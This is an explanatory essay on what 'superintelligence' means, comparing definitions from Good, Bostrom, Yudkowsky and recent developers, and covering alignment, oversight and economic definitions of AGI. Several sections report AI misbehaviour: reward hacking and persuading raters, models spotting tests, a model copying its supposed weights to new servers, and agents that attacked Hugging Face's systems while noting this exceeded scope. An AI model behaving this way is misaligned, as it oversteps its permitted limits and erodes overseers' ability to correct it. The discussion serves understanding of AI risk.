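# Superintelligence: what the word means, why developers say its safety comes first, and how competition to release AI bears on those reasons

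## Basic ideas: general AI, alignment and the companies aiming beyond human ability

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans by a wide margin across nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to planning and persuasion. Some definitions set the bar much higher than others. The idea dates from the early decades of computing, and in the 2020s it also became a business goal. Several of the companies pursuing it say that making it safe needs dedicated effort, while they compete with one another to train and release stronger models. Their arguments about safety rest on ideas about what intelligence is, how a company makes a model and what can go wrong with one.

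### Intelligence, narrow and general

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a well-known definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are computer scientists, reached this definition by comparing earlier ones and keeping the features that recurred. They compared more than 70, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of rival proposals. Most of the older definitions described an individual interacting with its surroundings, succeeding at some goal, and adapting when the goal or the surroundings change.

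IQ tests are poorly suited to measuring machine intelligence. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, with the average fixed at 100. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter object that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the whole distribution moves whenever the technology improves. The test items are also a problem, because feats of memory and arithmetic that once looked like hallmarks of intellect are trivial for a computer. Even chess turned out to be something computers could play well largely through brute-force search.

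Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a system counts as intelligent if it reaches goals, whatever goes on inside it, so calling it intelligent does not imply that it is conscious or has feelings. Intelligence also depends on the range of tasks a system can handle, so a program with one superb skill scores low. The definition leaves open how much each kind of task should count, which Legg and Hutter regard as a fundamental problem. Two people could rank the same two systems in opposite order if one gave most weight to mathematics and the other to running a household.

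General AI can do a wider range of tasks than narrow AI. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, counts both as superhuman in a single domain and therefore not as superintelligence. The boundary between narrow and general AI is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, classes a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because biologists can adapt such models to many problems about molecules. The chatbots and software agents that most people now mean by "AI" are general in a much broader sense, because one model can write, translate, program and answer questions about law.

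Researchers usually place artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, as a reference point between today's general-purpose systems and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues take the median human as their standard. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define AGI economically, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts depend heavily on which target is chosen. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey, whose dates have since aged, in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 69 years later, in 2116. But Sarma and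 colleagues also find that even people who share a definition and look at the same data disagree widely.

AI ability is uneven, or "jagged". A model can be far better than any human at one task and poor at another that a child finds easy, so AGI does not mean a machine with an average person's mix of abilities. By the time a system reaches the median human on its weaker tasks, it will be well beyond that level on its stronger ones. This is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects.

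By December 2026 the strongest models had come close enough to these reference points that the question was a practical one. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as AGI, according to *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news outlet Axios (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). In November an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, writes that the proof "sent the math world into disarray". Genewein and colleagues report that in the same year AI systems moved the 500,000 lines of code behind Bun, a programming tool, from one language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux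 operating system. In mathematics and software, the best systems now do work that used to occupy leading specialists. Most of these results are in fields where someone can check the answer, so they are weak evidence about tasks where success is a matter of opinion or takes years to show.

### How developers make a model

Developers train a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability, rather than programming its behaviour by hand. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. During pretraining, the network makes predictions about this material, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised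 chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet work as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people preferred. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the human rater with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

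Human judgement therefore enters when people choose the data, write the examples, rate the answers and design the automatic checks. The algorithm does the rest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen that compared with designing ordinary software, "you're sort of growing it".

A reward is only as good as the judgement behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The raters had rewarded persuasiveness when they meant to reward truth. Automatic checks don't rely on human raters, who can be fooled, but they exist only where a machine can verify success, and models sometimes find loopholes in them too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score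 without achieving the result that the score was supposed to measure.

### Alignment and oversight

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, but this definition does not specify which people. Depending on context, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* measures misalignment against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, and these can conflict. For example, a model that helps a fraudster write convincing letters is aligned with its user but with almost no one else. Developers who speak of aligning superintelligence usually mean the more basic problem of getting a system to pursue any intended goal reliably.

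Misalignment can arise without a mistake in the code. The feedback experiment is an example of goal misspecification, where the reward is an imperfect measure of the real aim. Goal misgeneralisation is subtler, because a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "collect the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour and rewards, so the researchers could not have determined from the training scores which goal the agent had learned.

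Training can instil the wrong goal, which is one reason developers also want oversight, meaning people's ability to judge, monitor and correct what an AI system does. Developers test models before release and read the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before answering. They also practise interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, hoping to catch mismatches between what a model reports and what it is computing. None of these methods is guaranteed to work. Models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be of good behaviour elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get really hard".

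### Accident, misuse and loss of control

AI can lead to harm in several ways, and the remedies differ. In an accident, nobody wants the harm and people can still put it right. For example, an AI system cited a bereavement fare that did not exist. The mistake was costly to anyone who relied on it, but people could correct it once somebody noticed.

Misuse is when a person uses AI for a harmful purpose. For example, a criminal might have a model find a flaw in a company's software and write code to exploit it. The model may be doing exactly what its user wants, so making it more obedient to its user would not prevent misuse and might make it worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

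Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or could do so only at extreme cost. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised this concern. In the standard hypothetical example, a system copies itself to outside computers, hides what it is doing and defeats attempts to shut it down. Parts of this behaviour have appeared in laboratories. When given the opportunity in one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. The full scenario would require a system with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gave it the access to do so. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring will catch the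 behaviour in time. The 2026 assessment judged that existing systems could not yet bring about such a scenario, but its evidence stops before December 2025.

An incident in July 2026 shows how misuse, misalignment and loss of control differ. OpenAI had set a group of its agents a coding benchmark to solve, but the agents instead attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. In written reasoning quoted by VandeHei and Allen, one agent acknowledged that the exploit was outside the intended scope but went on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it". This was more troubling than the phantom fare, because the agent had written down the limit it then crossed. No person had directed the attack, so it was not misuse. VandeHei and Allen call it misalignment, which seems right. It was not loss of control under the definition above, because OpenAI could still intervene, and it slowed its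 most advanced training while it strengthened security. Oversight was still strained, because the outside investigators had so much evidence that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they themselves described as often unreliable.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also lists losing control of AI systems separately from their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), links misuse to the safeguards that developers build and how they test them, and loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Misuse can still lead to loss of control. For example, a person might deliberately instruct a capable system to escape human control, out of malice or from a belief that AI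 deserves freedom.

### The developers

Seven companies have declared superintelligence an aim or an expected result. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders look ahead to superintelligence and call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to call this "powerful AI", and wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that it could be as little as one to two years away. Researchers at Google DeepMind have mapped possible routes from AGI to superintelligence and think it unlikely that AI will level off near human ability. Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team later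 that year. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, names a safe superintelligence as its only product. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has predicted AI that is smarter than all humans combined.

These declarations differ in strength. Safe Superintelligence has staked its whole business on the goal, whereas a prediction by Musk or a research paper from Google DeepMind does not commit anyone to a plan. OpenAI attaches a condition, with Brockman and its chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be.

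## Definitions that compare AI with human minds

Anyone who wants to limit superintelligence first has to define it. Most definitions compare a machine with people, and the comparison has three parts. The comparison class is the group of people used as the benchmark, which could be typical adults, the best experts, a large organisation or all of humanity. The margin is how far the AI must exceed them, and the task range is the set of tasks on which it must do so. Changing any of these can change whether the same machine qualifies. Suppose a program translates slightly better than the best professional translators. It is superhuman if translation is the only task and any lead is enough, but not if the lead must be wide or the tasks also include diagnosing illness and negotiating a lease.

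### Definitions from 1965 to 2026

I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing, gave an early and still widely quoted definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual in every intellectual activity. It had to cover every activity because Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" starts from the premise that designing machines is one of them. Good did not specify how far the machine must surpass human ability.

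The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the range slightly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creative work in science among those fields. The wording people usually quote today comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the intellect "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" here could mean typical ones. Thirty pages later, the benchmark is the best current human minds, and the range is "many very general cognitive domains". The book also has a category of "strong superintelligence", far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom called his definition tentative, but readers who quote different pages may mean very different machines.

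In *Superintelligent*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) grades a machine's performance separately in each cognitive domain. A subhuman machine does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman machine beats everyone most of the time, and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs so well that improvement is impossible. To count as a superintelligence, a machine must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, so a huge lead in one cannot make up for a deficit in another.

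In a Google DeepMind paper that first appeared in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar by comparing AI with organisations. Their benchmark is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, and do so about ten times faster. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of expert work, and the superintelligence would have to beat the result in about one year. Genewein and colleagues describe this as an informal characterisation, meant to mark a clear step beyond AGI rather than a sharp threshold.

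Most of these definitions leave the reader to judge how far an AI must outperform people. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives a numerical test. For each family of tasks, it divides the AI's average lead over a group of experts by the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average. The result must reach a set threshold, for example 2, in every family. This makes the definition testable, but a statistically secure lead can be small. Suppose the AI leads by one point on average, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1, so the ratio is 1 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5, so the ratio is 2 and the same AI passes.

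| Definition | Comparison class | Margin | Task range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | "Far" | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans; later in the book, the best current human minds | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest |
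| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale*, 2025 | Groups of experts, or the best existing automated systems | A statistically significant lead | Every family of tasks in the test |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | All humans | Significant, unless the AI is already optimal | Every cognitive domain |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Reliably better and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |

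The definitions differ most in what they compare AI with. A machine could far outdo every living chemist, lawyer and novelist, and so meet Good's definition, yet still fall short of what a pharmaceutical company achieves in a decade. Genewein and colleagues also consider a system that falls below Good's standard because it performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks but never above it. It would not outperform the best chemist in chemistry or the best lawyer in law, but no human has ever matched both, let alone the best in every other field. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

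### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that vastly outperforms any that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Speed is the easiest to put into numbers. A year has 8,760 hours, so a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 8.76 hours. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years' thinking in the same time. Physical processes would not speed up, though. To a mind running 1,000 times faster, a laboratory culture that needs a week to grow would seem to take about 19 years. Speed therefore helps most with work done entirely inside a computer, such as proving theorems or writing software,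 and much less with work that has to wait for experiments.

For the collective form, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He says a 50% rise in the world's population would not be enough, because a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing system, including humanity as it was in the early twenty-first century. The comparison needs a date because modern humanity might look close to superintelligent beside the people of the last ice age.

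Quality is harder to define, because nobody has met a mind of higher quality than the best human ones. Bostrom says a quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants. Some large animals probably have more raw computing power than people do. Good had noted an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. Bostrom attributes the human advantage to specific features of the brain, such as those that make complex language possible, rather than to raw computing power. He suggests that there may be equally useful mental abilities that no human has.

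Whether one form of superintelligence can replace another depends partly on how much time it has. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do with its present abilities, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after developing better tools or minds. He argues that the three forms have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually build the others. But he also thinks some problems may be too hard for any number of ordinary minds, because they can't be divided into steps that people can check separately. If building a better mind is one of those problems, the three forms don't have the same indirect reach.

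The forms clearly differ in direct reach. A fast mind can do a team's work by taking the jobs in turn, but the reverse is not always possible because some steps have to be done in order. If a tenth of a project has to proceed one step after another, even a million workers cannot finish it more than ten times sooner than one worker could. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one could. The notes mention the variety of knowledge in a group as a possible exception, but add that a single fast system could try varied approaches at different times. Speed cannot always replace quality either. Bostrom observed in his 1998 FAQ on superintelligence that no amount of acceleration would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one.

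MegaEarth also depends on the assumption that more scientists make more discoveries, which readers disputed in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*. One commenter used four lists of significant advances to calculate that advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably grown by about as much. The commenter blamed organisation, since scientists cannot read or absorb most of their colleagues' work. Others replied that earlier generations had taken the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each experiment was much harder than the one before. Nobody in this informal debate had data that could separate the two explanations. The difference matters for AI because copies of a program that share their memories might avoid the problem of organisation but would still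 face harder discoveries.

### Hard cases

A chess engine outplays every human by a wide margin, but it is not a superintelligence under any definition in the table, because it can only play chess. Bostrom allows the word for a single field if the speaker names the field, as in "engineering superintelligence". In that sense, Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, count both Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaZero, which also plays Go and the Japanese game shogi. Good was wary of even narrower skills, because a program might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap. He called that "a hollow victory" and proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. Erler and Müller also discuss a proposed AI adviser that would surpass any human expert in moral reasoning. Chess has a clear winner, but it is much less obvious how anyone would establish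 that such an adviser was better than the experts.

A million copies of an average office worker would get through an enormous amount of work, but they would still fail most of the definitions, because adding more workers does not make any of them more talented. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. The copies would not count as a collective superintelligence either, since they would have to outperform humanity, and a million people are a tiny fraction of it. Digital copies do have advantages over human workers. They do not tire, they can share one goal, and Bostrom suggests that they could synchronise their memories every hour, so that each knows what the others have learned. Those advantages might lift the group well above a human workforce of the same size. But identical copies also start with the same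 blind spots, so they may all make the same mistakes.

Large companies and the scientific community already do things that no individual can. Bostrom excluded them from his 1998 definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he was willing to treat firms and even humanity as intelligent systems, but they still did not qualify as superintelligences, because his definition of collective superintelligence uses the best existing systems as its benchmark. Genewein and colleagues exclude them in the same way. The exclusion matters in arguments about risk because, if a large company counted as a superintelligence, people would already have centuries of experience living with one, and the prospect of another would be less alarming.

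The definitions may also separate individual minds from groups too sharply. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a critique of Bostrom's book, argues that humans became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another and plan together, so individual and collective intelligence are hard to separate. It adds that a better definition of intelligence would have helped settle some of the book's arguments. The point about collective intelligence is a fair criticism of the phrase "the best human minds", since those minds use language, mathematics and libraries that other people built.

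Current models are so uneven that a system that leads the world in mathematics but fails at simple tasks is no longer hypothetical. Good's and Yudkowsky's definitions would exclude such a system because they allow no weak areas. Bostrom's phrases "virtually all" and "practically every" allow some failures, but he does not specify how many or how important they can be. Failing to count the objects in a picture might be harmless in a system that only proves theorems, but it would be serious in one that runs a warehouse.

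Good's definition, the strictest, requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass people in "all the intellectual activities". Read literally, this means that no such machine could ever exist. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can far surpass a person who already plays perfectly. Yudkowsky's "optimal" category solves this, because a machine that plays perfectly qualifies without having to win. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence which badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent instead, since the rules limit only the moves on the board.

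People who use AI are perhaps the hardest case for these definitions. Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in very close partnership. A benchmark based on such a partnership would rise whenever AI improved. In the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues describe, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, so they limit the humans in their comparison to 2010 technology. They also considered calling a system superintelligent only if adding a large group of people to it would make virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this definition, partly because the bar could be far higher and partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

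Fixing the date can overstate a machine's lead over the people who would supervise it. A machine that easily beats experts with 2010 tools might have only a modest lead over expert supervisors who use the AI of 2026. Bostrom's 1998 FAQ also blurs the comparison between humans and superintelligence, because it allows a human brain with added circuitry to count as a superintelligence.

### What the definitions leave out

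Bostrom deliberately left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The answer matters for how people should treat such a machine, but it has little bearing on whether the machine would be dangerous, because a system that plans better than its opponents can defeat them whether or not it feels anything.

The comparative definitions also do not specify what a superintelligence would want. Good half-seriously valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", so its value might be negative. In 1998 Bostrom included wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence must surpass humans, so a machine with terrible judgement about what matters would not have met his definition. In the 2014 book he says that an organisation could be a collective superintelligence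 if it were brilliant at business and technology, even if it failed to take precautions against existential risks and ended in total collapse. The later view suits safety arguments better, because including wisdom in the definition makes it easy to conclude from the word alone that a superintelligence would behave well.

Autonomy, the capacity to act without waiting for instructions, is also separate from intelligence. Good's and Bostrom's definitions both allow for a machine that sits idle until someone asks it a question. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be an effective agent as well. In his view, people should not expect to think of a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than the one it is following, or to know in which direction its estimates are wrong. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun might be wrong, but no human could predict that it would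 be too low. These claims are stronger than the claim that a machine would score highly on every test, and anyone who relies on them needs to argue for them separately.

Most of the definitions also leave out physical ability, but *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* requires near-maximal scores for embodiment. Bostrom concedes that where design and modelling cannot replace physical experiments, a superintelligence's advantage may depend on its access to equipment. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and that it might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. Yudkowsky agrees that such a machine would have limits, but warns against taking comfort from them, noting that a supernova's heat is also finite.

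Because of these omissions, calling a machine superintelligent establishes only that it has the abilities a loss of control would require. Someone who argues that superintelligence would be catastrophic must still explain why it would have harmful aims and how it would get the means to pursue them. A system could also be dangerous well before it met any of these definitions. Yudkowsky expects many or most alignment problems to appear short of full superintelligence, and recommends naming the particular ability that causes each one. For example, a system skilled at deceiving evaluators could defeat a safety test even if it was mediocre at chemistry.

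### Is there one scale to climb?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea, behind most of these definitions, that minds can be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent, with AI moving up past humans. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that there is no neutral way to decide how much each kind of task should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, equally plausible, gives a very different number. Using humans as the standard doesn't help, because human ability is also an odd mixture, in which people learn languages easily but cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether.

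One reply is that the definitions only require comparing performance on tasks, not measuring a single quantity called intelligence. For example, if a person scores 50 in mathematics and 50 in everyday tasks, and an AI scores 90 and 20, the AI has the higher average only if mathematics counts for more than about 43% of the total. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. A second AI that scores 90 and 70 beats the person whatever the weights. Yudkowsky's definition likewise needs no weights, because it requires a machine to be better than humans in every domain where a perfect score is out of reach, and unbeatable in the rest.

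I think this reply rescues less than it first seems to, and it protects the strict definitions better than the loose ones.

The words "virtually all" allow exceptions, and someone could have good reason to weigh an excepted domain heavily. The reply provides no way to measure the margin, since leads in chess and persuasion have no common unit. It also does not support claims about how fast intelligence grows. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence cannot grow exponentially without a scale on which to plot it.

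*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the word "general" and to human benchmarks, and argues that testing skills one by one is unworkable because the list of skills is endless. Its goal is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The main measure is how quickly the system adapts, so a machine that fails at a simple task today could qualify if it would soon master that task. This definition handles uneven ability better than a fixed list of tests, but it still compares AI with people, and an evaluator would still have to choose which new tasks to try.

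Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make an empirical prediction. They expect AI to remain a jagged, "strange intelligence" and think this much likelier than a machine that beats people at virtually everything. If they are right, a single absurd mistake is weak evidence that a system lacks ability elsewhere, just as optical illusions do not show that humans are unintelligent. An excellent IQ test score would be equally weak evidence of broad competence. They share the philosopher Susan Schneider's concern that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes anything greater could be caught off guard, because a highly capable system may never pass through a humanlike stage.

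## What companies and governments mean by the word

Companies and legislatures have more reason than philosophers to define levels of AI precisely, because a company's contract may change when AI reaches some level, and a legislature may want to ban anything beyond it. The companies' best-known definition is based on work, which people already count and pay for, rather than on a comparison of minds.

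### The economic definition

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition also affects what superintelligence means, because OpenAI later described superintelligence as a step beyond AGI, and because people conflate the two terms. Desmarais's Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, for example, expands AGI as "artificial general superintelligence". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work.

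The economic definition has advantages. Jobs include long, messy tasks that are hard to turn into a test, and customers spending their own money have a reason to notice whether the results are good. The definition also requires autonomy, which most of the comparative definitions leave out.

The definition is hard to apply. "Economically valuable work" includes nursing, roofing and cooking, so a system might need robots to qualify. If only work done at a computer counts, a system could qualify much more easily. Looking after one's own children may not count because it is unpaid, although the same work done by a nanny does.

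The word "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. Imagine an economy with 100 hours of work a week, 40 of them in offices at $50 an hour and 60 in care and manual jobs at $20. If an AI outperforms people at all the office work and none of the rest, that work makes up only 40% of the hours but 62.5% of the wages, or $2,000 of the $3,200 total. Counting tasks could give almost any answer, since the count depends on how finely somebody divides each job.

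The threshold also changes once AI starts doing the work. If competition drives the price of office work down from $50 an hour to $2, those 40 hours are worth $80 a week, while care and manual work is still worth $1,200. The AI is as capable as before, but it now outperforms people at only about 6% of the work by value. For office work to make up half the total value again, customers would have to buy 15 times as much of it. Fixing prices at a particular year would solve this, as Genewein and colleagues do when they fix the technology available to their human experts at 2010 levels, but the charter does not name a year.

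OpenAI's wording compares AI with "humans" and does not specify which ones, so a system could meet the definition without exceeding a single expert. A program that did every office job better than the average employee, but worse than the best tenth, could take over most of the paid work in the example while falling far short of Good's definition. Conversely, an AI that surpassed every living mathematician would barely count toward meeting OpenAI's definition, because very few people earn a living by proving theorems.

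"Outperform" is also ambiguous, because employers care about price as well as quality. Many would accept slightly worse translations at a hundredth of the cost, and the AI would then replace translators without outperforming them in quality. For arguments about safety, the larger problem is that some dangerous abilities are not jobs. A system could become good at deceiving its supervisors and copying itself to another computer long before it passed an economic test.

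### A definition in dollars

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, had a financial stake in how AGI was defined. Microsoft had rights to use OpenAI's technology, but not AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had dealt with this by agreeing that OpenAI would have reached AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit.

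The profit figure is wrong as a definition of intelligence, because profit also depends on competition, prices and the cost of chips. Two companies could own identical models, and only the one with fewer rivals might reach the figure. A company could also reach it with a mediocre chatbot and a strong advertising business, or miss it by giving a far better model away. The figure was still sensible as a contract term, because accountants can estimate profits and neither side could settle the matter by announcing that a machine had become intelligent enough.

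In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The agreement moved the decision from accountants to specialists, but the specialists would still need a definition of AGI, and the announcement did not supply one. Extending Microsoft's rights probably did more than the panel to calm the dispute, since much less now depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

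### How the developers' wordings differ

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and match the productive activity of one of the largest corporations. These are separate conditions, since a million copies of an average clerk might match a corporation's output without expert skill, and a brilliant system that took months over each answer would produce too little. "Most domains" is also a much weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all".

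This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and by itself it commits OpenAI to little. The three men proposed policies alongside it, including international inspection of any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. They wanted models well below the threshold to be exempt, and warned that holding ordinary systems to similar standards would weaken the focus on the most powerful ones.

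OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) does not define superintelligence, but it sets a firmer condition. It says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". This value statement includes a rule that takes effect only after somebody decides that a system is superintelligent. OpenAI recommends minimal extra regulation for AI at about the level of late 2025, and close work with several governments if superintelligence arrives too fast for society to adapt in the usual way. Whoever decides where superintelligence begins therefore also decides which rules apply to a product.

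In April 2026, OpenAI's policy proposals described superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when AI assists them. This was a higher standard than in 2023, when the comparison was with experts. Also in April 2026, Altman (2026) used the word without defining it in *Our principles*, where he warned of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and hold the power.

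The April wording is OpenAI's most useful description for questions of oversight, because the people who supervise an advanced system will have AI tools too. If they cannot match the system even with those tools, checking its work becomes much harder. But OpenAI also sells such tools, and improving them makes it harder for a later model to count as superintelligent. The wording describes a capability and does not oblige OpenAI to do anything when a model meets it.

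Amodei has avoided both common terms. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he complained that "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered science-fiction baggage and hype. He proposed "powerful AI" instead, which he summarized as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. It could use a computer much as a remote worker does and work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed.

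Amodei's description is more modest than superintelligence in one way, because the system need not exceed Nobel winners by a wide margin. But a million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human work in a year, although they might not organise themselves well enough to use the time. The group of 20,000 experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard would have only a fiftieth of that. Amodei's description combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence (speed, numbers and quality), but requires only a moderate amount of quality.

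In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says powerful AI is likely if the trends linking computing power to ability continue for just another year or two. This is a claim about capability that could soon be proved wrong. The obligations Anthropic proposes for itself and its rivals depend instead on how much computing power a model uses. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing for any model above a set threshold, in four areas of risk that include biological weapons and loss of control. Those duties would apply even if nobody could agree whether powerful AI had arrived.

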